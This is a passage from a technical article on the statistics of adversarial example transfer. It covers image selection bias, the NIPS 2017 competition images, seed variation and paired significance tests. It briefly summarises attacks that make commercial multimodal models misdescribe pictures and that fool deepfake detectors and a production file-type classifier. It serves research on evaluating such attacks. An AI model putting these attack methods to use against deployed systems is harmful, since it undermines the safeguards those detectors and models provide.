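Ozbulak and colleagues suggested removing the images with the highest and lowest q to make experiments more stable. When they removed a quarter of the pool at each end, the gap fell from 12.5 to 7.6 points. Part of that drop would occur whichever images were removed, because draws of 1,000 from a smaller pool share more images. The table below compares the supplement's gaps for PGD from ViT-B to ViT-L with those the formula predicts.

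| Pool, by q | Images | Average rate | Lowest to highest draw | Gap | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 19,025 | 44.7% | 38.7–51.2% | 12.5 | 11.8 |
| Lowest tenth | 1,904 | 27.5% | 23.2–30.8% | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Lowest quarter | 4,758 | 32.2% | 27.7–37.2% | 9.5 | 10.1 |
| Highest quarter | 4,758 | 63.0% | 57.9–69.7% | 11.8 | 10.4 |
| Highest tenth | 1,904 | 72.8% | 69.2–77.4% | 8.2 | 7.5 |
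| Middle 80% | 15,219 | 43.5% | 38.8–47.3% | 8.5 | 11.7 |
| Middle 50% | 9,511 | 42.0% | 37.8–45.4% | 7.6 | 11.4 |

The predicted gap is within about a point and a half of the published gap for the first five pools, but it is more than three points too high for the two trimmed pools. The published gap fell by 4.9 points from the full pool to the middle half, while the predicted drop was only 0.4 points.

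Removing fragile images can't explain the rest, because the formula rules it out. With this pool and this average rate, a gap of 7.6 points would be normal if each draw had about 2,000 images, or if there were roughly 120 draws instead of 10,000. Other results in the supplement by Ozbulak and colleagues are less striking. For PGD, the gap fell from 13.6 to 10.8 points for transfer from AlexNet to SqueezeNet, and from 12.3 to 10.1 for transfer from ViT-L to ViT-B. For MI-FGSM, the gap for transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 rose from 8.1 to 10.5. At least two entries in the supplement also list a maximum perturbation size below the average, so there may be recording errors. Ozbulak and colleagues published their statistics for every image, and rerunning the draws from those would probably settle the matter.

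### Random noise and systematic bias

Choosing images at random adds noise to a transfer rate, but using four times as many images halves the standard error. A larger sample doesn't remove the bias that comes from choosing images systematically. A researcher who attacked all 4,758 images in the highest quarter by q would find a transfer rate of 63.0% from ViT-B to ViT-L. That rate would have no sampling noise, but it would be 18.3 points above the rate for the full pool.

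Trimming is also a systematic choice. In the table, it lowers the average rate only from 44.7% to 42.0%, but for CW from ViT-L to AlexNet it lowers the rate from 12.5% to 4.0%. Most of that attack's successes are in the highest quarter, where the rate is 41.5%, so trimming discards most of the successful transfers the experiment was meant to measure.

A researcher can use q without this bias by fixing how many images come from each group, for example 250 from the lowest quarter, 500 from the middle half and 250 from the highest quarter. This keeps the average the same as in the full pool but narrows the expected gap only slightly. From ViT-B to ViT-L with PGD, differences between the three groups account for only about 5% of the variance, so fixing their shares would lower the gap from 11.8 to about 11.5 points. From ViT-L to AlexNet, where q matters much more, the gap would shrink by about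 15%.

Biased selection can also distort comparisons between attacks. From ViT-B to ViT-L, MI-FGSM leads PGD by 22.8 points in the lowest tenth of images by q but by only 2.9 in the highest tenth, where both attacks succeed on most images. Maho and colleagues found that the ranking of attacks reversed with the distortion an image needed to fool the target. On images that needed little, the ordinary white-box attacks DeepFool and BP transferred better than DI, an attack designed for transfer. DI did much better on images that needed more. A study that selected easy images could therefore rank these attacks in the opposite order to one that selected hard images.

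Ozbulak and colleagues' panel-wide filter has the same kind of bias, because images that even the weakest model classifies correctly tend to lie further from the decision boundaries. The transfer rates they report are probably lower than they would be if only the source and target models had to classify the images correctly.

### The class an image starts from

Class is another source of bias, especially for targeted attacks. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer …?*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) built 30 broad categories from ImageNet, then trained the source models on 15 and the target models on the other 15. They used a related source category as a stand-in for the desired label. For example, to make a target model predict "snake", they pushed the image towards "lizard" on the source models. They limited perturbations to 16/255 and used only starting images that the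 target model classified correctly.

Averaged over all starting categories and six target models, the stronger attack produced "snake" 56.5% of the time. The rate was 84% for pictures of monkeys and 32% for pictures of clothing, so a study that used only pictures of monkeys would overstate the average by more than 27 percentage points. For the label "beetle", with "insect" as the stand-in, the average was 32.0%, and the rate ranged from 16% for pictures of fungus to 51% for pictures of terriers. The best starting category changed with the label.

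The attacker's target label also matters. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used the image-and-text model CLIP as the source for attacks on classifiers of CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. Of five target labels, "bicycle" had the highest average success rate across the seven attacked models, 93.6%, and "road" had the lowest, 40.5%. The paper suggests that some classes depend on colours or broad shapes that a small perturbation can't easily imitate. But attacks aiming for "road" succeeded on 93.1% of images against a vision transformer and only 14.6% against a ResNet, so the difficulty depends on the combination of label and model.

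Similarity between the starting picture and the target picture, which the attack is meant to imitate, may explain a little of this. Jia and colleagues compared their successful and failed attacks on 12 multimodal models. On all 12, the successful attacks had started from pictures slightly more similar to the target, which Jia and colleagues present only as an association. The agreement across models is also weaker evidence if the same pictures were easy to attack on all of them.

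### How far difficulty belongs to the image

If some images are simply hard to attack, a researcher could measure their difficulty once and use it to balance every later experiment. Maho and colleagues found some support for this. When one attack needed a large distortion for a given image, source and target, other attacks usually did too. But they tested only 100 images, and each comparison held the source fixed. Changing the source can make the same image much easier to attack, since even the leading source was best on only about 60% of the images.

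*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* shows on a larger scale how much the source matters. With an average source, its two attacks succeeded on 7.21% and 19.52% of images. When the researchers counted an image as a success if either attack fooled the target using any of the other 59 detectors as the source, the average rate rose to 96.37%. The rate rose this much because different sources succeeded on different images.

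Close relatives of the target produced part of that increase. After the researchers excluded sources that shared the target's network design or contained all its training data, the rate was 64.48%. About a third of the images therefore resisted every remaining source, which leaves room for some images that are hard in general. (Both figures are upper limits, because an attacker would need feedback from the target to know which version to use.)

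Perturbation size also matters. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial images that exploit real patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit quirks of one model. With small perturbations, a sizeable share of the images were bugs and hardly transferred. An image close to the source model's decision boundary is easy to attack on that model, but the smallest perturbation that works may fail on another.

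Other recent research on image difficulty is mostly about training. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) selects easier images for training because hard ones make the decision boundary curve more sharply around them. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds that hard images can reduce the benefit of adversarial training. In this research, "hard" describes images that a model struggles to learn, rather than images that are hard to attack. The 2026 paper scores difficulty by the distance between a model's predicted probabilities and the true label, which is almost the same as the mean squared error that Ozbulak and colleagues tested. That error had a correlation of 0.56 with transfer counts under PGD, so images that are hard to learn tend to be easy to attack. A researcher who uses a published list of "hard" images for a transfer study could therefore get an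 unusually high transfer rate.

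## The NIPS 2017 competition images

Many researchers reuse a set of 1,000 images that Google Brain released for a competition at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference, rather than choosing their own. They usually call it the "ImageNet-compatible" dataset because its labels come from ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

### How the organisers collected and scored the images

Teams submitted attack and defence programs, and the organisers ran every attack on their images and every defence on the results. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* lists three requirements for the images. The task had to be hard enough to be interesting, teams had to be able to reuse existing classifiers, and nobody could have already tuned a method to the images. ImageNet's categories met the first two requirements. To meet the third, the organisers collected pictures that no public dataset had used. A pretrained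 ImageNet classifier proposed the labels, and people checked them. The organisers released 1,000 images for development, which later studies use, and kept another 5,000 secret for the final.

Tramèr and colleagues, who supplied a baseline defence, instead describe the images as part of the ImageNet test set, chosen to be easy. The disagreement is puzzling because Alexey Kurakin co-wrote both papers. The organisers' account is more detailed, but under either account the images should be easier than a random sample.

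Let D be the set of defences, N the number of images, a(I_k) the attacked version of image k, y_k its true label and t_k the label chosen for a targeted attack. The scores were

$$\text{untargeted} = \frac{1}{|D|N}\sum_{d \in D}\sum_{k=1}^{N} 1[d(a(I_k)) \neq y_k]$$

$$\text{targeted} = \frac{1}{|D|N}\sum_{d \in D}\sum_{k=1}^{N} 1[d(a(I_k)) = t_k]$$

The untargeted score is the error rate on all images, averaged over defences, so a program that returned the images unchanged would have scored the defences' average error on clean images. Such mistakes add almost nothing to the targeted score.

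A defence's score was the share of attacked images it labelled correctly, averaged over all attacks. Errors on clean images therefore counted against it, which is reasonable because a defence that often mislabels ordinary pictures is of little use. These errors can account for a large part of a good defence's losses. In the first development round, Tramèr and colleagues' network came first with a score of 95.3%. It labelled 97.9% of the clean images correctly, so about 2.1 of the 4.7 points it lost probably came from images it mislabelled even without an attack.

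The winning untargeted attack earned 410,363 of a possible 525,000 points (105 defences with 5,000 images each), or 78.2%. This isn't a pure transfer rate, because attackers could compute gradients on part of what they were attacking. Tramèr and colleagues had published their network after the first round, and most of the final defences built on it. The baseline version of this network scored 77.3% in the final. The winning targeted attack scored 40.2%, although its team had seen no targeted transfer in its own tests. According to *CAAD 2018*, a report by the winners of the successor contest's attack tracks, the 2017 team relied on white-box success against classifiers that most defenders used. Every targeted attack scored zero against at least one defence.

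The final scores also mix perturbation sizes. The organisers randomly chose a limit of 4, 8, 12 or 16 steps for each batch of 100 images. Later papers usually allow 16 for every image.

### What the selection did to clean accuracy

If a classifier proposes the labels and people keep only the pictures it labelled correctly, the set contains none of that classifier's mistakes. It also contains fewer mistakes by similar classifiers. For another model, the expected error on the set is

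$$1 - \frac{P(\text{both models right})}{P(\text{labelling model right})}$$

The source-correct filter had the same effect in the invented experiment, where it lowered the target's clean error from 30% to 22.5%. The drop would be larger for real ImageNet models because they share more of their mistakes. Two models with 75.6% accuracy are both right on roughly 70% of images, so keeping only the images the first model gets right would lower the second model's error from 24.4% to about 7% or 8%.

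Measured errors fit this prediction fairly well. *CAAD 2018* gives clean errors for several networks and defences on all 1,000 images. *Natural Color Fool* (2022), which introduces an attack that recolours pictures, gives them for 20 networks and defences, some of which are also in *CAAD 2018*.

| Network or defence | *CAAD 2018* | *Natural Color Fool* |
|---|---|---|
| Winning defence of 2017 | 1.7% | 2.0% |
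| Second-placed defence of 2017 | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial training | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| Inception v3 | 3.1% | 19.2% |
| NASNet | 1.9% | – |
| DeiT-S, a vision transformer | – | 5.8% |
| ResNet-50 | – | 7.5% |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial training | – | 7.7% |
| VGG-19 | – | 11.4% |
| ViT-S, a vision transformer | – | 13.3% |
| ResNet-18 | – | 16.1% |
| Three other adversarially trained networks | – | 19.8–29.2% |

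On the full ImageNet test set, Inception v3 had a clean error of 22.0% and the Inception ResNet v2 with ensemble adversarial training had 20.2%. Most of those errors are gone on the competition images. This suggests that the people checking labels discarded mislabelled pictures instead of correcting the labels, though the organisers don't specify which they did. The lowest errors are below the predicted 7% or 8%, perhaps because the labelling classifier, which the organisers don't name, was especially similar to these networks, or because the pictures are easy in other ways.

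The two figures for Inception v3 differ by 161 images. The pictures are an unlikely cause, because the two papers' counts for the other three systems they share differ by at most seven images. The 19.2% is also odd because VGG-19 errs on only 11.4%, even though its close relative VGG-16 is much less accurate than Inception v3 on ordinary ImageNet images. The two papers may have used different weights, image sizes or pixel scaling. Whatever the cause, an attack on the second copy starts with about 16 more percentage points of "success" than an attack on the first.

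Selection helped the last group in the table much less. These networks still misclassify a fifth to nearly a third of the clean images. Clean errors are therefore a more plausible source of the floor just below 40% in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, but they may not explain all of it, because the highest clean error rate, 29.2%, is well below that floor.

A second column of the benchmark also seems to have a floor. I-FGSM scores 26.2% against a defence called RS, and the stronger MI-FGSM scores only 27.4%. I-FGSM scores only 5.9% against the defence that won in 2017. The part of an attack's score that comes from images the defence misclassified before the attack could therefore vary by 20 points or more within one row of results.

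The results in *Natural Color Fool* show how much this can distort a comparison between defences. ReColorAdv, an earlier attack that shifts an image's colours, has a success rate of 32.9% on the least accurate adversarially trained network and 5.6% on the winning defence of 2017. These models already misclassify 29.2% and 2.0% of the clean images, respectively. If those images stay misclassified under attack, ReColorAdv overturned only 5.2% and 3.7% of correct predictions, although the raw rates make the first model look almost six times as easy to fool.

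Another attack, cAdv, recolours parts of the image and has a 27.8% success rate against a defence that converts images to grey. That defence already misclassifies 26.7% of clean images, so the attack added about 11 errors per 1,000 images.

Across the paper's 11 defences, unchanged images would have an average attack success rate of 16.3%, because the defences already misclassify that share. ReColorAdv scores 22.8% and the paper's own attack 48.1%, about twice as much. After subtracting the clean error, the new attack adds 31.8 points and ReColorAdv adds 6.5, an almost fivefold difference. Counting images that were already misclassified therefore understates the new attack's advantage here.

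### Why researchers still use the set

One reason to use only 1,000 images is to limit computation. Wang and colleagues run each targeted attack for 300 steps, which requires at least 300,000 gradient computations per source model for that set. The 50,000 ImageNet validation images would require at least 15 million, and the benchmark covers more than a hundred attacks.

The set also includes a target label for every image. The success rate of a targeted attack depends heavily on the target label, so two attacks are hard to compare if they were tested with different target labels. Because the images, true labels and target labels are fixed, researchers can in principle add a new attack's results directly to an existing table.

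Using the same set doesn't guarantee comparable results. Wang and colleagues' benchmark attacks all 1,000 images, shrunk from 299 by 299 pixels to 224 by 224, while *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, from July 2026, uses a filtered 500. In the benchmark, I-FGSM images made on ResNet-50 fool a ViT 7.5% of the time and a Swin transformer 15.7%. In the July 2026 paper, PGD, a nearly identical attack with the same limit of 16/255, fools ViT-B 3.0% of the time and Swin-B 6.8%. Images that the models misclassify even without an attack could explain differences of this size, though the step sizes differ and the networks may too.

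The set has 1,000 pictures for 1,000 categories, or about one per category. That is too few to tell whether an attack works much better on some categories than on others. The set's size also limits the precision of any rate measured on it.

Reuse has also undone the organisers' third requirement, that nobody should have tuned a method to the pictures. The organisers kept the final 5,000 secret for that reason and intended the other 1,000 for tuning. Researchers have now developed attacks on those 1,000 for nine years and usually report results on the same pictures.

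*Natural Color Fool* shows what this tuning can look like. The attack draws on a library of colour schemes, and the paper compares success on the target models across library sizes. With no library, 18.6% of images made on Inception v3 fooled VGG-19. With the largest library, which the paper adopted, 57.6% did. Tuning to 1,000 particular pictures couldn't plausibly produce a gain that large, but it could produce a gain of a point or two, and some published attacks differ by no more than that. Running a range of published attacks on new pictures collected in the same way would show how much of their progress carries over.

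### Watermarks and free successes

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, considered the set and rejected it. They study attacks that may change a picture without any limit per pixel, for instance by recolouring it, and ask people whether the results look modified. They give three reasons for their decision:

- Some of the pictures are already modified or look as if they were. Their examples include a watermark with a red border, a blue-green tint and an artificial background.
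- The model under attack should easily classify the clean pictures, so that attackers don't get some successes "for free".
- Datasets like this one tend to give every picture the same width and height, which is unrealistic.

The first reason is decisive for their purpose, because a watermark can make people rate an untouched picture as modified. It matters less for a transfer rate, since a watermark that doesn't change a model's clean prediction doesn't necessarily help the attacker. ImageNet's validation images have the same problem. When Fazlija and colleagues inspected them, they had to crop, replace or drop pictures in 553 of the 1,000 categories. The third reason also matters little for most transfer studies, because they resize every picture before classifying it.

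The second reason applies to any study that counts errors on all 1,000 images. Its effect depends on the target. The table shows that about 20 images count as successes without any attack on the best defence, compared with 292 on the least accurate network.

Their work on ImageNet suggests that images with more than one correct label may be another source of easy successes. They first removed validation images that contained no ImageNet object or more than one, which left 39,394 of 50,000. A photograph of a skier on a mountain can correctly be called "ski" or "alp", so an attack that changes the label from one to the other hasn't caused a real mistake. The competition's organisers checked that each proposed label was correct, but they don't mention checking that it was the only correct one.

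The replacement set that Fazlija and colleagues built is also strongly selected. They started from the five images in each category that one adversarially trained ResNet-50 labelled correctly with the highest confidence, then removed or replaced unsuitable ones by hand. The resulting 2,966 images look clean, and that network labels all of them correctly before any attack, though other models can still get some wrong. Images that a model labels with high confidence tend to be hard to attack, so transfer rates on this set would probably be lower than on ordinary photographs.

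### Two samples drawn from ImageNet

Dong, Liao and colleagues won both attack tracks in 2017. Their paper, *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), introduced MI-FGSM and used 1,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set for its main experiments, not the competition images. They kept only images that all seven of their models classified correctly, because they considered success rates less meaningful otherwise.

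Dong and colleagues' sample is the same size as the competition set, but a low score on it means something different. I-FGSM images made on Inception v3 fooled the Inception ResNet v2 with ensemble adversarial training 4.1% of the time, and MI-FGSM raised this to 7.8%. That network's clean error on the competition images is between 2.1% and 4.2%, depending on who measured it, so a score of 4.1% there could consist entirely of images it misclassifies without any attack. On Dong and colleagues' images, the same score means that the attack overturned 41 correct predictions.

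As with any panel-wide filter, anyone who adds an eighth model must either accept its clean errors or remove more images. This choice doesn't arise with the competition set, which keeps images even if some models misclassify them.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a later contest that used a larger sample with a similar filter. The organisers took 15 validation images from each of the 1,000 categories, and the target models classified all of these images correctly. They split the 15,000 images into three sets of 5,000, one for each stage. Teams could debug their methods on the first set and had seven days with the second. They never saw the third, on which the organisers ran the submitted programs themselves. This design limited tuning to particular images far better than reusing one public set does, though all the images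 came from a dataset that researchers already knew well.

The success rate was again the error rate over all images. Because of the filter, it should exclude errors that the networks already made without an attack, unless the defensive preprocessing caused errors on clean images. However, the organisers replaced all three target networks between the first and second stages, and their description doesn't specify which networks the filter used. If it used only the first three, the second-stage scores include the new networks' errors on clean images.

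The two stages are also hard to compare because they used different networks and images. One team's success rate fell from 95.1% to 80.0%, while another's rose from 46.1% to 76.0%. Either change could reflect the new pictures, the new targets or changes to the team's method. The team whose rate rose finished second overall despite its low first-stage rate, because human judges decided the final ranking and credited image quality as well as fooling the model.

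## Seeds, sample size and whether a difference is real

Suppose one attack fools a target model on 58% of 1,000 images and another fools it on 55%, with the same images, models, perturbation limit and counting rule. MI-FGSM and FGSM differ by about this much on VGG-16 in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. The difference could still disappear if someone repeated the experiment, and how likely that is depends on which parts they repeat.

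### Four sources of variation

Chance enters a transfer experiment in four places:

- which images the researcher drew
- random choices inside the attack, such as a random starting point or random changes to the picture at each step
- the seed used to train the source, which fixes its initial weights and often the order of its training data
- the seed used to train the target, which does the same for that model

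If a researcher runs an attack several times on the same images and the same trained models, the standard deviation over those runs captures only the randomness inside the attack. Let p_i be the probability that a run fools the target on image i. If runs on different images are independent, the standard deviation of the success rate over n images is

$$SD_{\text{runs}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)}$$

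An image on which the attack always succeeds or always fails adds nothing to this sum. FGSM makes no random choices, so the standard deviation of its success rate over runs is zero. Its success rate would still change with a new sample of images, and the choice of images is the only source of the 12.5-point range that Ozbulak and colleagues found.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, measured how much one attack's results vary with the random seed. The attack edits a picture inside an image generator, using the probabilities the target returns to choose each edit. They ran four versions with three seeds each against eleven classifiers, on the NIPS 2017 competition images. Across seeds, the standard deviation of accuracy under attack was at most 1.2 percentage points for any single classifier and at most 0.3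 for the average over all eleven.

The 1.2 is a standard deviation over three runs, so the highest and lowest results must be between two and three points apart. It is the largest of 44 such figures, and a typical one is about 0.6. By comparison, the standard error from drawing 1,000 images is about 1.1 points at the 13.4% accuracy in question.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the differences between their versions exceed the variation across seeds. That is fair for the attack's own randomness, but it doesn't settle how much seeds matter for transfer attacks. Their attack has no source model whose seed they could vary, and they did not retrain any of the eleven targets.

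### What retraining the models changes

Katzir and Elovici trained one source network on MNIST and 100 targets with the same architecture and training data, which differed only in their random initial weights. They made 100 adversarial versions of each of 1,000 images and recorded what share of the targets each version fooled. They then repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with VGG-19 networks and 100 images.

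Their summary figures allow a rough split of the variation. A yes/no outcome with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.230 for the 36% rate on CIFAR-10. The share of targets fooled had a standard deviation of 0.45 across all adversarial versions, or a variance of 0.203. The remaining 0.028 comes from targets responding differently to the same adversarial version. Among versions of the same original image, the standard deviation of the share fooled averaged 0.19, or a variance of about 0.036.

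| Share of the variation in outcomes | MNIST (8% transfer) | CIFAR-10 (36% transfer) |
|---|---|---|
| Which image | 43% | 72% |
| Which adversarial version of that image | under 1% | 16% |
| Which retrained target | 56% | 12% |

On CIFAR-10, an adversarial image usually fooled nearly all of the targets or almost none. On MNIST, the choice of target mattered most, although the targets differed only in their initial weights. Rerunning the attack on the same image made the least difference on MNIST and little on CIFAR-10, so a standard deviation over attack runs would have missed most of the variation in both experiments.

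These percentages describe outcomes on individual images, and the overall success rate can vary much less. A new target seed may make the attack fail on 50 images where it had succeeded and succeed on 50 where it had failed, which leaves the rate unchanged. But the new seed may also make the target easier or harder to fool in general, and attacking more images does not average out that effect.

To test the effect of the source's seed, Katzir and Elovici trained two VGG-19 sources that differed only in their initial weights. They attacked the same 100 images on both sources with the same settings, then checked each resulting pair of adversarial images against 100 targets. The two outcomes agreed in 80% of cases for untargeted success and 82% for targeted success, but in many of those cases both images had failed. When they left out adversarial images that fooled no target from either source,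 agreement fell to 27% and 14%.

Excluding joint failures removes only agreements, so the second pair of figures had to be lower. But the first pair makes the sources' agreement look stronger than it is. In the untargeted test, the two sources disagreed in 20% of all cases and in 73% of those left after the exclusion, so the remaining cases are about 27% of the total. Both sources succeeded in at most 27% of those, or about 7% of the total. Their average transfer rate must therefore have been between 10% and 17%. At 17%, two sources with unrelated outcomes would agree about 71% of the time.

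That rate is also far below the 36% in the earlier CIFAR-10 experiment, which used the same architecture, training data and attack. With 100 images the standard error is about 4 points, so a new draw of images alone would rarely produce such a gap. The new source seeds may explain the gap, unless Katzir and Elovici also changed the attack's settings.

The agreement figures still aren't enough to determine how much the transfer rate varies with the source's seed. The two sources' rates could differ by anything from 0 points, if the disagreements split evenly, to 20 points, if they all favoured one source. The choice of attack probably also exaggerates the effect of seeds. Katzir and Elovici used HopSkipJump, which moves along the source's decision boundary and leaves its images very close to it, so a slight shift in the boundary is enough to change the outcome. An attack that uses its full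 perturbation limit usually pushes images further across.

A larger test, on files instead of images, measured transfer between a model and a retrained copy. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika, a neural network that identifies file types so that Gmail can send each attachment to the right malware scanner. They changed a few bytes in each of 1,130 files, ten from each of 113 types. With ten bytes changed, files altered to fool one model fooled a copy trained with another seed 35% of the time, compared with the 90% they report for direct attacks on the target.

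Sampling error on 1,130 files is under 3 points either way, so the drop is real, but an attack that still works on a third of files is a serious threat. The seed may not be the only cause of the drop. Nasr and colleagues state that their substitute models differ from the target in initialisation and data order, but they also assume an attacker who collects similar training data instead of the exact set. Kurakin and colleagues found the same kind of drop in image classifiers with their two copies of Inception v3.

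This measures the average loss from moving to a retrained model, not how much the 35% would vary from one retrained source or target to the next. An attacker can depend less on any one source by training several. When Nasr and colleagues computed each change on many models with different seeds at once, transfer was nearly as successful as a direct attack.

### More images or more models

If a researcher averages over n images, S trained sources and T trained targets, the standard error of the transfer rate is roughly

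$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{T}}$$

Here σ_S and σ_T are the standard deviations of the rate across source seeds and target seeds. The first term includes the variation from sampling the images and from running the attack once on each.

Suppose the rate is 58% and σ_S and σ_T are both 2 points, a figure invented for illustration. With 1,000 images and one training of each model, the standard error is 3.2 points. Attacking 50,000 images lowers it only to 2.8. Attacking the original 1,000 images with five sources and five targets lowers it to 2.0. A paper that trains each model once sets S = T = 1, and its error bars usually leave out the last two terms.

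The seed matters less in a comparison between two attacks that use the same source and target, because a seed that raises both rates equally doesn't change the difference between them. The researcher then needs to know only whether the seed changes which attack has the higher transfer rate.

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) tested a ranking of sources in this way. They ran ten repetitions on images of the handwritten digits 8 and 9. In each, they trained the targets on 5,900 images and the sources on 5,900 others, then attacked 1,000 test images. The sources they compared were a simple and a complex version of each of five kinds of classifier. Their attacks pushed each image as far into the wrong class as the perturbation limit allowed, so the images didn't sit on the boundary, unlike those in Katzir and Elovici's experiments.

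For each of five kinds of classifier, Demontis and colleagues counted how often the simple version transferred better than the complex one in ten repetitions. If the two were equally good, the probability that all ten repetitions favour the same version would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 0.002, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as nine to one would be 0.021. They report p-values below 0.01 for all five kinds, so all ten repetitions must have favoured the same version for each kind. On average, the simple versions transferred better.

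This design counts retrained models instead of images, so its conclusion also applies to newly trained models. But it also redraws the training data and test images, so it can't isolate the effect of a seed. MNIST has only about 13,800 images of these two digits, and any two of the ten source training sets share roughly 43% of their images. The binomial test treats the repetitions as independent despite this overlap, so it slightly overstates the evidence.

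### How precise one rate is

For a single rate, the Wilson interval is a good measure of the uncertainty that comes from drawing images. A 95% interval contains every true rate that a test at the 5% level would not reject. With an observed rate p over n images and z = 1.96, it is

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 580 successes in 1,000, the 95% Wilson interval is 54.9% to 61.0%. The simpler formula, p ± 1.96 standard errors, gives nearly the same result here but fails near 0% and 100%. For 97 successes in 100, its upper end is 100.3%, while the Wilson interval is 91.5% to 99.0%.

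*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports exactly that result. Its attack, VISTA, makes commercial multimodal models describe one picture as if it were another. The paper tests VISTA on 100 random pairs, each with a competition image to perturb and a second picture to imitate. Against GPT-5, VISTA succeeds on 97% of the pairs, and M-Attack, an earlier method, succeeds on 96% (Wilson interval 90.2% to 98.4%).

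The lead is a single pair. A language model judged which attacks succeeded and agreed with human judgement on 93.7% of 300 samples, so judging errors alone could reverse the order. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, VISTA's success rate is 70% (interval 60% to 78%) and the best earlier method's is 20% (13% to 29%). 100 pairs are plenty to establish a difference of that size.

### Two attacks on the same images

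The intervals for the attacks at 58% and 55% overlap. A standard test for two proportions divides the difference by its standard error, which uses the average of the two rates, 0.565:

$$z = \frac{0.58 - 0.55}{\sqrt{0.565 \times 0.435 \times \frac{2}{1000}}} \approx 1.35$$

If the attacks were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise about 18% of the time, so the difference is not statistically significant. But the test assumes that each attack had its own random sample of images. Here both attacked the same 1,000 images, so much of the sampling error affects both equally. If the sample happens to contain many easy images, both rates rise.

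McNemar's test uses only the images on which the attacks had different outcomes. Let b be the number that only the first attack fooled and c the number that only the second fooled. If the attacks are equally good, each of these images is equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss, and

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

The attacks fooled 580 and 550 images, so b − c is 30. But b + c can vary widely, and it can't be calculated from the published rates.

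| | Few images separate the attacks | Many images separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Both attacks succeed | 525 | 365 |
| Only the first succeeds (b) | 55 | 215 |
| Only the second succeeds (c) | 25 | 185 |
| Neither succeeds | 395 | 235 |
| McNemar's z | 3.35 | 1.50 |
| 95% interval for the lead | 1.3 to 4.7 points | −0.9 to 6.9 points |

Both columns produce the same two percentages, but the first attack is almost certainly better on images of this kind in the left column, while its lead in the right column could easily be luck. If the attacks' outcomes were unrelated, only one of the two would succeed on about 492 images, and McNemar's z would be 1.35, the same as in the unpaired test. Attacks on the same source and target usually succeed on many of the same images, so the unpaired test tends to miss real differences.

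A reader who has only the rates can't tell which of these columns applies, and z could be as low as 1.0 or as high as 5.5. Authors therefore need to publish the outcome for every image, which for 1,000 images and one attack is a list of 1,000 ones and zeros. Anybody could then compare a new attack with an old one without rerunning the old one.

The exact version of McNemar's test replaces the formula with coin-toss probabilities. If two attacks differ on only six images and the same attack succeeds on all six, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.031. With five images it is 0.063. A lead of fewer than six images therefore can't reach the usual 5% threshold, however large the sample. Six images is 0.6 percentage points on a sample of 1,000 but 6 points on a sample of 100. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy find that a version of VISTA that first questions the target beats one that doesn't by 4 points on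 both GPT-5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, but neither gap could pass this test.

### A paper that tests its differences

*ARMOR++* (Korgialas, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to attacks on deepfake detectors. In its attack, language models choose and combine five kinds of perturbation so that a detector accepts a fake face as real. The attack computes the images on three detectors, and the images are then tested on two others. On 713 fake images, with a vision transformer as the target, ARMOR++ succeeds 44.3% of the time and its predecessor, ARMOR, succeeds 39.6% of the time.

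Overlapping confidence intervals don't show that two attacks are equally good. The Wilson intervals for ARMOR++ (40.7% to 48.0%) and ARMOR (36.1% to 43.2%) overlap, and an unpaired test would give z of about 1.8, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. But ARMOR++ succeeded on 74 images where ARMOR failed, and ARMOR succeeded on 40 where ARMOR++ failed. The exact McNemar test, which compares the attacks image by image, gives a p-value of 0.0019. The 95% interval for ARMOR++'s lead is 1.9 to 7.7 percentage points.

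Korgialas and colleagues also avoid claiming significance for differences they didn't test. On a set of higher-quality fakes, ARMOR++ leads by 3.8 points against the same target, but they ran no paired test and describe the result only as a consistent ordering. On 200 images from another dataset, the lead is 3.5 points, and they don't claim that the improvement is significant.

Each method was run with three seeds, and an image counted as fooling the target if at least two of the three runs succeeded. This gives one outcome per image and reduces the influence of a lucky run, but it slightly changes the success rate being measured. If each run succeeds on an image with probability p, the majority succeeds with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is 35% at p = 0.4 and 65% at p = 0.6. The vote therefore understates a single run's success rate on difficult images, where p is below 0.5, and overstates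 it on easy ones. Averaging the three outcomes for each image would avoid this, but the simple form of McNemar's test would no longer apply.

The three seeds vary the attack's random choices, such as its search for the best mixture of perturbations. Korgialas and colleagues describe only one training of each detector. Their test therefore supports a claim about new images of the same kind on these detectors, but it doesn't establish that ARMOR++ would also do better on retrained ones.

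### Why three seeds on 1,000 images are not 3,000 trials

Repeat runs on the same images add much less information than new images would, because an image that is easy to attack in one run is usually easy in the next. Pooling three runs on 1,000 images into 3,000 trials would shrink the Wilson interval for a 58% rate from 54.9–61.0% to 56.2–59.8%, which would be right only if the three outcomes for each image were unrelated. Korgialas and colleagues avoid this mistake by computing their intervals from 713 images rather than 2,139 runs.

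If ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same image, m runs on n images are worth about

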